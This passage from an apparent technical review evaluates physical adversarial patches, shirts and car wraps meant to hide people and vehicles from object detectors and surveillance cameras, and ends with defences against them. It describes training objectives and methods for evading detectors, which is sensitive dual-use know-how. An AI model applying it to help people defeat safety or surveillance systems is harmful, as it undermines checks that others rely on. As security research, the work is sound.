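where f_i is the share of frames in which the attack works in distance range i, n is the number of ranges, d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to memorise a sign. When they applied this to their recreated attacks against the models used for training, the success rate of Eykholt's attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of Zhao's from 87.1% to 45.1%.

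These estimates depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the carmakers knows. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 m in about 2.2 seconds. If an attack works in 90% of frames at every distance, the formula gives a success rate of 79% for t = 1 second but about 1% for t = 0.05 seconds. Wang and colleagues averaged over that whole range of t. The formula also treats successive intervals as independent, which becomes less realistic as they get shorter.

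Of the two cars that recognised stop signs, C2 remembered them and two attacks worked on it, while C1 did not remember them and every attack failed. Memory therefore cannot explain the difference. C2's detector may resemble the models used for training, but the researchers could not check this because they had no access to the detector.

The low driving speed may also have made the attacks less successful. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, starting about 50 m from the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover that distance at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it has far more chances to detect the sign and keep it in memory. Some patterns that failed in the car park might work at normal speeds, though faster driving would not help the attacks on C1 if its detector recognises the altered signs.

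A car's memory of earlier detections helps appearing attacks only if a brief detection is enough for the car to register an object. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a printed fake stop sign fooled YOLOv5 in only 47.8% of frames at night, but the researchers argue that a car that remembers brief detections would still register the sign. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) found that fooling a different driving system took more persistent errors. In simulation, a fake stop-sign pattern on one pedestrian's T-shirt never stopped the car in ten runs. When two pedestrians each wore half of the pattern and walked alongside the car, it stopped in up to half of the runs.

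## Printed tests on people and clothing

People are harder to hide than stop signs, which are flat and rigid and have a front that an attacker can cover completely with a pattern. People vary widely in appearance, are found in many kinds of scene, and may face the camera or turn away from it. A pattern on the chest doesn't cover the face, arms and legs, which leaves plenty of evidence of a person for the detector. On a shirt, the pattern also folds and stretches as the wearer moves.

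Thys and colleagues put their 2019 patch on cardboard, which avoided the problem of moving cloth. They filmed people holding the 40 cm square and judged that it worked quite well. They published a video but no success rate. They expected a good clothing simulation to make a T-shirt version possible.

### Posters

Wu and colleagues took 630 photographs at 15 locations. At each location they photographed ten printed patches at two distances and two heights, for a total of 600 photographs. The other 30 were presumably controls in which the person held no poster. Four of the patches had worked well in digital tests, and three were variants of the YOLOv2 patch trained differently. The last three were controls: a white poster, a crop from a Seurat painting, and the YOLOv2 patch held upside down.

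They counted a full success when the detector drew no box for the person, a partial success when it drew a box that covered less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise.

The trained patches beat the controls on both AP and success rate, and the YOLOv2 patch lowered AP the most. The same patch performed poorly when turned upside down, so the poster's size and busy texture can't explain its effect.

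Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid was the hardest detector to fool with posters, even though the YOLOv2 patch had transferred to it very well in the digital cross-test. FCOS, a one-stage detector without template boxes, was the easiest to fool, and none of the patches had been trained on it. FCOS estimates how close each position is to the centre of an object, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the poster disrupted this estimate by covering the middle of the body. But the control posters covered the same area and did not fool FCOS, so the trained pattern must have contributed too.

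### What a patch loses between screen and print

Patches that worked well digitally also tended to work well as posters, but all of them were less effective in print. Wu and colleagues considered three possible causes. The camera's processing and the detector's pixelation might alter the pattern, digital pasting might leave artefacts around the patch's edges that help the attack, or a large print might look different from the digital original.

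To investigate, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls" by printing 20 photographs from COCO, laying small paper patches over the people in them, and photographing the result. These patches worked only slightly better than the posters. Since the small prints reproduced the originals well, the team attributed the weak performance mainly to the imaging process, including pixelation, compression and the camera's own adjustments.

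The dolls are good evidence that using large prints and real bodies makes the patch only slightly less effective. They are weaker evidence that the camera makes it less effective, because every doll was also printed, and a paper patch lacks the artefacts of digital pasting. Printing photographs with the patch already pasted in, then photographing the prints, would keep those artefacts and show how much they matter.

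In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a patch's effect is lost when it is printed and filmed. They tested five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. Without a patch, the average confidence of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN was 0.97. Digital patches lowered it to 0.66, but the same patches printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90. Printing and filming removed about three-quarters of the effect, even with an industrial printer and a camera half a metre away.

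They attribute the loss to wrong colours and to noise in the camera image. On average, 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and the printed patch, but this counts even the smallest difference, and 78.26% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest differences are more informative, averaging 221 levels out of 255 for printing and 75 between successive photographs. However, a slight misalignment at a sharp edge could also produce a difference of 221 levels, so colour error may not be the whole explanation.

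Whether a printed patch works can depend on the camera. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed people carrying printed patches with two ordinary cameras and four phones. They took 20 photographs per patch with each device and ran YOLOv5 on them. The table gives the share of photographs in which the detector missed the person.

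| Printed patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thys and colleagues | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wei and colleagues, no camera model | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Wei and colleagues, full method | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

The 2019 patch worked a third of the time with the Canon but was useless with the iPhone, so testing with only one of the cameras would have been misleading. T-SEA tends to break one detection into several partial boxes, and it did badly partly because Wei and colleagues count an attack as a failure even if the only box covers half the body. Wu and colleagues might have counted some of those cases as partial successes.

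The full method simulates how a camera turns raw sensor readings into a picture, including noise removal and corrections of colour and tone. Training alternates between 20 steps that strengthen the patch and 20 steps that adjust six camera settings to weaken it. This raised the average success rate from 70% to 96%. Choosing the settings at random gave 68%, so the gain came from training against settings chosen to weaken the patch.

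The digital results of Wei and colleagues don't consistently support their conclusion that camera processing weakens patches. The patch by Thys and colleagues hid 20% of people without simulated processing and 23% to 38% under four camera settings. Random noise also hid more people under those settings, so the processing may have made people harder to detect in general. The experiment is strong evidence that results vary between cameras, but it doesn't show how much of the usual drop in effectiveness from screen to print comes from the camera.

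### Shirts and moving cloth

Wu and colleagues also printed eight shirts and photographed a person wearing them at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances, for a total of 360 photographs including controls. Sweatshirts with patterns made for YOLOv2 had a success rate of about 50% against that detector but did not transfer well to others. AP fell by much more than the success rate alone would explain, because even when a detector found the wearer, it often drew several fragmentary boxes.

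Larger patterns worked better than smaller ones, and repeating the pattern across the shirt did not make it less effective. FCOS was the detector most vulnerable to posters but was quite robust to shirts. Wu and colleagues suggest that a patterned shirt looks more like the clothing in the training photographs than a poster does. A poster test may therefore be a poor guide to how a detector responds to clothing.

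As noted earlier, simulating crumpled fabric during training made the pattern less effective, even on a real shirt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, reported the opposite. They based their simulation on real cloth by filming people in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard and locating up to 128 corners of the pattern in each frame. They then described the movement of the cloth between two frames with a thin plate spline, a smooth mapping that bends an image to fit a set of matched points:

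Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + sum over i of cᵢ × U(distance from p to corner i), with U(r) = r² log r

Here Δ(p) is how far the pixel at p = (x, y) moves in one direction, and a second equation gives its movement in the other. If a₀ is 5 and the other coefficients are zero, the whole pattern moves by 5 pixels, as it might when the wearer steps sideways. The terms with a₁ and a₂ stretch or tilt the pattern, and the sum bends it. Because the researchers know where each corner lies in both frames, they can find all the coefficients by solving a set of linear equations.

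They applied these deformations to the pattern during training, along with the usual random changes in size and brightness. To predict printed colours, they photographed 960 coloured squares on a T-shirt and fitted a formula to the results. They used this formula instead of the non-printability penalty.

The printed test used 24 new videos of two or three people walking, one of whom wore the adversarial shirt. The confidence threshold was 0.7, at which both detectors found over 97% of people in normal clothing. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. In the digital test, success also required the detector to find the other person, who wore normal clothing.

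| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, printed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Same, without cloth deformation | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |

Simulating cloth raised the printed shirt's success rate by 20 percentage points on YOLOv2 and 21 on Faster R-CNN. The two weaker shirts also serve as controls for the effect of covering the chest. Xu and colleagues made the 2019 pattern the same size as their own, so covering the chest with a busy print can account for at most 18 of the 57 points on YOLOv2.

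Printing reduced the success of their own pattern by about 23% on both detectors, whether or not training had included cloth deformation. The digital test placed the patterns on videos of people in the checkerboard shirt, so it probably included the effect of moving cloth. If so, the remaining loss must come from something else, such as colour, the camera or the new locations. This fits the conclusion Wu and colleagues drew from the paper dolls.

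The two groups may disagree about cloth simulation because they simulated different deformations. Wu and colleagues crumpled the patch at random, which can produce folds that a worn shirt never makes, and their patch was already weaker in digital tests. Xu and colleagues used only deformations measured on a moving person. They also tested on video of people walking, which gave the simulation more deformation to correct than the still photographs that Wu and colleagues took. Nobody has compared random and measured deformations on the same shirt, so this explanation is untested.

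Making the pattern by Xu and colleagues smoother also improved its results in print, though it lowered them digitally. With a low total-variation penalty, the pattern reached 82% on YOLOv2 digitally but only 51% in print. With a penalty three times as high, it reached 74% digitally and 57% in print.

The shirt worked best within 4 m of the camera and within 20° of facing it. At 30°, part of the pattern turned out of view and success dropped sharply, and beyond 7 m the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly. In separate posture tests on YOLOv2, the attack's success rate was 63% for running in place, 53% for crouching and 32% for sitting, which hides more of the shirt. Covering enough of the pattern with a hand could also defeat the attack. Crowded surroundings mattered less, with success rates from 54% at a busy crossroads to 73% in an office.

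The confidence threshold of 0.7 also raises the attack's measured success rate. A wearer detected with a confidence of 0.6 counts as hidden, but YOLOv2 would report that person at its default threshold of 0.25. In digital tests, a pattern made for one of the two detectors fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, give another reason why folds and hands make patches so much less effective. They found that the parts of a patch depend on one another, so spoiling one small segment can disable the whole pattern. To reduce this dependence, they erase random blocks of the patch during training, which forces the remaining blocks to work without them. They report better results than earlier attacks, especially in real-world tests.

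*DAP*, a later paper by Guesmi and colleagues (2024), also reports a benefit from simulating creases. It reports attack success rates of up to 82.28% digitally against YOLOv7 and 65% in print against YOLOv3-tiny, a small model running on smart cameras. The 65% figure comes from 100 images of a person holding the patch, so it doesn't show how well the crease simulation works on clothing someone is wearing.

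### Clothing that covers more of the body

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, from April 2026, tested a 24 cm square printed patch on volunteers, with 20 trials at each of three distances and three angles. It reports high success rates, which were highest when the person faced the camera. But the furthest distance, labelled "far-range" in the paper, was 1.5 m, and many surveillance cameras are much further from the people they record. The rates are also imprecise because each setting had only 20 trials. If 16 of 20 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The test compared people wearing the patch with people wearing no patch, so it does not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the body.

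Most of the other recent work covers the whole outfit. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, measured how much this helps by placing patterns on a digital 3D model of a person. They compared how often YOLOv5 missed the person when each pattern appeared once and when copies of it covered all the clothing.

| Pattern | One patch | Whole outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 12.6% | 62.1% |
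| T-SEA | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| Random camouflage | not tested | 12.8% |
| *AdvTiles* | not tested | 97.5% |

Random camouflage hid the person no more often than a single 2019 patch did, so covering the clothes with just any pattern is not enough. But repeating an existing trained pattern over the whole outfit raised its success rate by about 50 percentage points. The new method was only 3 percentage points ahead of T-SEA when both covered all the clothing. The new method's main advantage is that its pattern looks like ordinary camouflage, because it consists of small tiles in a fixed set of colours.

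Full coverage also helps when a person turns, because some of the pattern stays in view. Wang and colleagues printed their design on clothing and report success rates above 90% at most viewing angles. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, and the success rate of an earlier adversarial camouflage varied greatly with the angle.

Distance remains a problem. The next table gives success rates from their digital test.

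| Distance | *AdvTiles* | Random camouflage | Patch by Thys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 1.4% |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 13.9% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 28.1% |

The detector missed more people in random camouflage as they moved away, so part of the trained pattern's success at 9 m is not due to training. The trained pattern's lead over random camouflage shrank from 79 points at 3 m to 29 at 9 m. The 2019 patch never did better than random camouflage, so its higher success rate at 9 m probably reflects the detector's difficulty with small figures.

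*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports the highest success rate for a printed attack among these studies. Its shirt and trousers hid the wearer from an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96.06% of frames, averaged over two actors who turned in circles in front of the camera. During training, the researchers shifted the pattern randomly over the clothing so that it would still work if the garments didn't sit exactly as planned. In the digital test, random texture on the same clothes left AP at 88.52, while the trained texture cut it to 0.03, so occlusion explains very little of the drop.

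However, an attack in the printed test counted as a success if no "person" box had both a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with the wearer. A confident box around only the upper body could therefore count as a success, while Wei and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. The 96.06% is not directly comparable with their results or with the 57% for the T-shirt, which also covered much less of the body.

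Clothing can also hide people from thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible colour. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), volunteers stood 3, 5 or 7 m from a camera running YOLOv9. The adversarial clothing succeeded 80.11% of the time indoors and 76.85% outdoors. Clothes with a random pattern succeeded about a third as often, at 26.53% indoors and 23.03% outdoors, while the rates for ordinary clothes were 7.12% and 8.38%. The attack weakened quickly beyond 8 m.

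*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) targeted detectors that combine visible-light and thermal cameras. Five volunteers wore the clothing at distances of 2 to 15 m and at all angles, with random-pattern and ordinary clothing as controls. The paper reports that the adversarial clothing evaded several of these detectors. *VFACamou* (2026) filmed people outdoors as their posture, distance and angle changed continuously. It reports that its printed textures stayed effective, but it counts every frame without a detection as a success, including any in which the detector would have missed the person anyway.

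### Simon Weckert's shirt

In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, Koebler (2026) describes trying a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes that the artist Simon Weckert designed in response to AI surveillance cameras. Koebler stood in front of a camera connected to a large screen, where a YOLO detector had drawn a box labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared when Koebler held up the shirt, came back when Koebler moved it away, and disappeared again when Koebler put it back.

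The repetition makes it unlikely that the detector stopped detecting the reporter by chance. But the reporter held the shirt instead of wearing it, so the demonstration did not test how well the pattern works on a moving body. The article also does not mention a trial with an ordinary shirt held in the same place, which would have shown how much of the effect came from covering the body.

Weckert made the shirt after police installed object-recognition cameras at Kotbusser Tor, a subway stop in Berlin. The police have not said which detection software the cameras use, so, Weckert told Koebler, it is impossible to be sure the shirt works on them. Printed shirts transferred poorly to other detectors in the tests by Wu and colleagues, which supports that caution even if the police use some version of YOLO. Weckert expects to need a new pattern for each new version.

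## Printed tests on vehicles

A car's roof is rigid, so a printed pattern on it doesn't crease as it does on a shirt. But in the first printed tests on cars, researchers filmed them from buildings and drones, and from that height a roof-sized pattern takes up only a small part of the image.

### On the roof, around the car or at its sides

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared three ways of hiding a car from a detector that uses overhead images: a rectangle on the roof, three strips on the ground around the car, and two on the ground at its sides. The strips leave the car unaltered and exploit the detector's use of the surroundings.

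The detector is a YOLOv3 model trained on overhead pictures of cars. Woo and Lee trained each patch to minimise

L = highest objectness in the image + 0.01 × NPS + 2.5 × TV

This is the loss that Thys and colleagues used to hide people. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, an earlier study by Andrew Du and colleagues, used the same detector, loss weights, and sizes for the roof and around-car patches, but did not use side strips.

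Woo and Lee also trained some of the patches on simulated weather. After pasting in the patch, they applied one of seven equally likely options to the whole picture: brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. To simulate rain, for example, they added grey streaks, blurred the picture and cut its lightness by 30%.

The table shows their digital results on pictures of a side street taken from tenth-floor height, with no weather added at test time. The last column gives the average drop in a car's objectness score.

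| Patch | mAP | Fall in objectness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.22 | – |
| Roof, random pattern | 20.01 | 29.06% |
| Roof, trained without weather | 5.98 | 72.59% |
| Roof, trained with weather | 4.10 | 53.76% |
| Around the car, random pattern | 27.28 | 20.65% |
| Around the car, trained without weather | 7.46 | 85.51% |
| Around the car, trained with weather | 4.93 | 79.37% |
| Sides, random pattern | 39.65 | 15.66% |
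| Sides, trained without weather | 10.85 | 67.43% |
| Sides, trained with weather | 5.54 | 66.46% |

The fall in objectness and mAP give different results. The around-car patch lowers objectness the most, and weather training weakens every patch by that measure. The roof patch is the strongest by mAP, and weather training improves every patch by that measure, including in a second test with simulated weather. Woo and Lee conclude from objectness that weather training doesn't help, but their mAP figures suggest it does.

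The drop in the cars' scores and the change in mAP can diverge because mAP depends on how the boxes rank, including false ones, and not on the size of that drop. Neither measure gives the number of cars the detector misses at a fixed threshold, and Woo and Lee don't report that number.

They attribute the lost accuracy mainly to the trained patterns. By mAP, that isn't true of the roof patch, because a random pattern on the roof already removes 36 of the 50 points. Patterns trained without weather remove 70% of the mAP that a random pattern leaves for the roof patch, and 73% for each of the other two. The trained patterns are therefore about equally effective in all three positions, and much of the roof patch's advantage comes from covering the car.

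Woo and Lee also varied the smoothness penalty (TV) for the around-car patch. Objectness fell by 33% without the penalty, 81% at a weight of 1 and 47% at a weight of 40. They say an unpenalised patch lacks the regularity it needs for physical use, but that doesn't explain the result of a digital test. A likelier reason is that the strips lose fine detail when they are shrunk to fit the picture. At a weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour but still lowered objectness more than twice as much as random strips, so random noise may be too weak a control.

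### Whether the digital ranking held in print

The results for printed patches in Woo and Lee's paper come from Du and colleagues, who are credited in the caption. All 11 scores and the total numbers of video frames are the same in both papers. Nobody has printed the side strips or the weather-trained patches, so it is unknown whether weather training helps outdoors.

Du and colleagues filmed three cars in a side street from about 40 m up and in a car park from a drone at 60 m. They had trained the patches on photographs of the same two places, which Thys and colleagues had suggested an attacker might do. The table gives each car's average objectness with the printed patch divided by its average without one, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

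| Place and car | Conditions | Roof | Around the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey | parked, sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Street, grey | parked, shade | 0.255 | not tested |
| Street, grey | moving | 0.343 | not tested |
| Street, white | parked, sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Street, white | parked, shade | 0.197 | not tested |
| Street, white | moving | 0.286 | not tested |
| Car park, grey | parked, sun | 0.509 | not tested |
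| Car park, white | parked, sun | 0.746 | not tested |
| Car park, blue | parked, shade | 0.208 | not tested |

The printed roof patch outperformed the printed around-car patch in both direct comparisons, reversing their digital ranking by objectness. In the digital test by Du and colleagues, the around-car patch lowered objectness by an average of 81% and the roof patch by 71%. On the two parked cars in the sun, the printed roof patch lowered it by about 75% and 72%, no less than it had digitally, while the around-car patch lowered it by 57% and 25%. Woo and Lee's ranking by mAP, which favoured the roof patch, agreed with the printed result.

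Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch is more reliable because it stays aligned with the car as it moves, whereas a small error in placing the strips changes their alignment with it. This explanation is plausible but rests on two results for the strips. The test location mattered just as much. On the white car in the sun, the roof patch scored 0.285 in the street and 0.746 in the car park, and the latter is almost the same as the strips' score in the street.

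Du and colleagues did not film a random pattern, so the best available control is their digital one. A random roof patch lowered objectness by 29% in the street pictures and 51% in the car park pictures. The printed roof patches had a clearly larger effect than this in the street. In the car park, they lowered objectness by 49% for the grey car and 25% for the white one, less than the random patch did, so covering part of the roof might explain the entire effect. The strips lowered objectness by 25% on the white car, barely more than the 22% for random strips.

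A large drop in a car's objectness score doesn't always hide the car from a detector. In the example frames, roof patches lowered two cars' scores from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396, and the strips lowered a third car's score from 0.914 to 0.288. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss all three cars, but one with a threshold of 0.25 might still report them.

### The Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, fixed a patch 4 feet (1.2 m) square to the roof of a Jeep Wrangler and had a drone follow the Jeep around a property in the Californian desert, mostly at a height of 400 feet (about 120 m). They also laid patches on the ground along the route. They found no frame in 22 videos in which a patch worked as intended. Faster R-CNN still detected the Jeep, usually as some kind of truck, and drew no false boxes on the patch.

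The researchers checked for mistakes. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage still worked, so the scenery did not explain the failure. Close-up phone photographs of the prints produced false detections, while a photograph of a white wall produced none, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. But the false detections disappeared when they photographed the Jeep with several patches attached, so they suspected that scale and lighting were the cause.

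The researchers considered the mismatch in scale the most likely cause, and they had trained nearly all their patches without random transformations. The sun also caused glare, the Jeep kicked up dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the Jeep. The detectors had been trained on other kinds of overhead images, which the researchers considered realistic, but this made conditions harder for both attacker and defender.

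The patches that worked digitally were designed to raise the detector's whole training loss, not specifically to hide vehicles. Hartnett and colleagues made them with Lee and Kolter's attack, which can raise that loss by creating false boxes. On a model trained to find one type of military vehicle, the larger patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.02 but average recall only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the detector still found nearly as many vehicles as before. On a model trained on overhead pictures of cars, average recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01, though a random patch of the same size alone lowered it to 0.38.

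Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that putting such a patch on the Jeep would do little to hide it, since any false boxes would still mark its position. They put it there so they could film it against many backgrounds. The patch's failure to produce any false boxes is therefore the more informative failure, because false boxes were the effect it produced most easily on a screen.

The patches that worked for Du and colleagues had several advantages over those in the Jeep test. They were trained to lower objectness, at roughly their real size and on photographs of the scene itself, and the camera was only a third to half as far away. They also attacked a different detector. The Jeep test mainly shows how patches perform when an attacker cannot prepare them at the place and height where the camera will be. It doesn't show that roof patches fail in general, and Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge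 that other attacks might succeed.

### A whole car in camouflage

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered the bodywork of a Peugeot 307 with matte film printed with an adversarial texture. An earlier study had trained the texture against YOLOv3 on a 3D model of a different car. Di and colleagues matched the texture to the Peugeot part by part and blended the seams. They enlarged it from a version made for a 1:24 scale model, using a neural network to add detail.

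They photographed the car outdoors before and after wrapping it, from all sides, from the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They then ran six detectors on the 394 photographs at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The table gives the share of cars missed.

| Detector | Unwrapped | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| RT-DETR (transformer-based) | 0.00% | 2.50% |
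| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% |

Two detectors missed the wrapped car less often than the unwrapped one. Di and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that the two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart. If differences in light and camera position can lower the miss rate by 3 points, they can also raise it by 3 points, so the wrap may not have caused the small rises for YOLO11 and RT-DETR. The 13-point rise for YOLOv5 is harder to explain this way. However, the test didn't include a wrap with an ordinary pattern, so even that rise could be partly due to how unusual a patterned car looks.

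The texture was much more effective in simulation, where it raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 28.78% to 59.50%. That is a 43% drop in detections, compared with 14% on the real car. For RT-DETR, the drops were 58% in simulation and 2.5% on the real car. Di and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on the real car to stretching and cropping the texture to fit a different car, enlarging it, and the usual losses from printing and daylight. They add that detectors trained on a dataset as varied as COCO may already be robust. The windows, wheels and headlights also stayed uncovered, and in some photographs they seem to have been enough for the detector to recognise a vehicle.

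Two smaller tests lack a comparison with the unwrapped car. In one, which used 200 photographs taken towards evening, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time. Di and colleagues conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage by hiding its detail. But Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car just 0.5% of the time in the evening, compared with 13.6% by day for the car without camouflage, so the evening photographs may have been easier.

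Di and colleagues also took 26 photographs from a drone, in which detectors labelled the car as a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. They see this as evidence that the camouflage is strongest from above, where mostly the roof is visible, but the viewpoint alone could have caused these errors. The detectors had trained on COCO, and when Hartnett and colleagues ran a COCO-trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary overhead pictures of cars without patches, its mAP was 0.00.

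### Coloured squares on model aircraft

In August 2026, Guo and colleagues published *ColorFD*, a black-box attack that places four squares of plain colour on each target. The squares have no fine pattern that a printer or camera could spoil. They tested the attack on aircraft, not cars, but say that nothing in the method restricts it to aircraft.

The digital test used 100 overhead images containing 407 aircraft. An attack succeeded if no "aircraft" box with a confidence above 0.3 had an IoU of at least 0.3 with the real aircraft. When the search focused on the most sensitive parts of each aircraft, the success rate was 78.87% on YOLOv3u, 79.61% on YOLOv5u and 88.21% on Faster R-CNN. Random noise had a success rate of at most 11.30%, so covering parts of the aircraft explains little of the effect.

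An unrestricted search did better on Faster R-CNN, with a success rate of 95.09%. Guo and colleagues think a two-stage detector's final scores are a less reliable guide to its sensitive regions, because an attacker without access to the model can't see what the region proposal network is doing.

In a much smaller physical test, Guo and colleagues stuck squares of coloured paper to four alloy model aircraft and photographed them with a fixed camera. The colours and positions of the squares were slightly off, but YOLOv5u no longer detected any of the four aircraft, so the attack can tolerate small errors of this kind. The test does not show whether the attack works at other distances or angles, and the researchers give no success rate over repeated photographs.

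### The noRecognition car

The most public test of a patterned car took place in August 2026. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity specialist, runs a project called noRecognition that generates patterns meant to confuse detection software. With the video channel Donut Media, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of these patterns and drove it past a licence-plate camera made by Flock. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards, as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

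Swearingen claims more broadly that his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock. The claim is based on about 31.7 million tests, which Fast Company (2026) describes as digital. The count is little evidence of how well printed patterns work, because the model that generates the patterns learns by trial and error and most of those tests may be failed attempts. Neither article gives success rates, thresholds or results for a control pattern.

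The film of the test came out later and showed a more modest result. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras*, published in September 2026, the camera's software was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

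The public evidence is limited to one camera missing one car, which was wrapped in a way that made it unfit for the road. This fits the finding by Di and colleagues that uncovered parts can let a detector recognise a car. It doesn't show that the adversarial pattern caused the miss, because Carscoops mentions no trial with a plain wrap over the same surfaces, and a car without visible windows may be hard to recognise whatever its colours.

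According to TechSpot, a wrapped car still appears in the camera's footage, but the software may not flag it as a vehicle. Swearingen says the Flock camera saves no photograph when its confidence is below 75%, so a missed detection could leave no stored picture. If a camera films continuously, anyone who watches the recording will see the car, and its pattern makes it unusually easy to pick out.

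## Defences against vanishing patches

An operator can try to remove a patch from the image before the detector runs, retrain the detector on patched images, or add a second model that raises an alarm when an object seems to be missing. All three work against some patches, but their success depends heavily on whether the attacker knew about the defence.

An adaptive attacker does know, and trains the patch against the detector and the defence together. If D stands for whatever the defence does to the image, the attacker's objective becomes

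minimise over P: E over I, t of [ L_det( f( D( A(P, I, t) ) ) ) ]

The only change from ordinary patch training is the addition of the defence, D. If D includes a step with no useful gradient, such as a threshold, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if that step left its input unchanged.

### Finding and removing the patch

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence, SAC, that blacks out the patch. A segmentation network marks each pixel as patch or background. The researchers trained this network on 55,000 patched images, then on patches designed to fool it.

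The resulting mask may have gaps, so SAC assumes that the patch is a square of one of a few sizes. It blacks out every square of side s for which

(pixels where the mask and the square disagree) / s² ≤ γ

With γ = 0.3 and a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the network can get 3,000 pixels wrong and SAC will still cover the whole patch. This guarantee depends on the network's mask being roughly right, which an adaptive attacker tries to prevent.

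In the SAC paper's test on COCO, a 100-by-100-pixel patch at a random position cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 49.0 to 14.4. SAC restored it to 45.0, and to 44.0 when the attack was adaptive. Without both the completed squares and the training of the segmentation network on patches made to fool it, mAP under adaptive attack was only 18.7.

*DisPatch* replaces suspicious pixels instead of blacking them out. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, to fill in missing parts of a picture:

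1. Divide the image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells.
2. Hide the white cells and let the model fill them in from the black ones, then do the reverse. Together, the two results form a completely regenerated image.
3. Measure how much each pixel changed, and smooth these differences.
4. Sort the pixels into two groups, those that changed a lot and those that changed little.
5. Replace the pixels that changed a lot with their regenerated versions and keep the rest.

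The model learned from ordinary photographs, so it tends to redraw a patch as something more ordinary. The sorting step always produces two groups, so the defence also replaces some pixels in images without a patch. In the tests, mAP on those images still rose slightly, from 93.9 to 95.1.

The defence raised mAP under attack from 68.6 to 89.3, averaged over three attacks and three detectors. In the printed-patch test, YOLOv3 missed the person in at least 80% of frames without the defence and in between 17% and 26% with it. Processing takes 0.32 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, so the defence suits recorded surveillance video better than a moving car.

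### Nine defences under the same attacks

Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences on the same images. They applied each of their 94 patches to 1,000 photographs from Inria and COCO, which gave 94,000 images. For hiding attacks, they put a patch on every labelled person. The table gives AP for people, averaged over 11 detectors, and the lowest AP for any combination of detector and hiding patch.

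| Defence | How it finds the patch | Clean images | Patched images | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | poor reconstruction by a network trained on clean images | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | segments that differ from their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | a detector trained on patches | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | abrupt changes between pixels | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
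| Ad-YOLO | an extra "patch" class in YOLO | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
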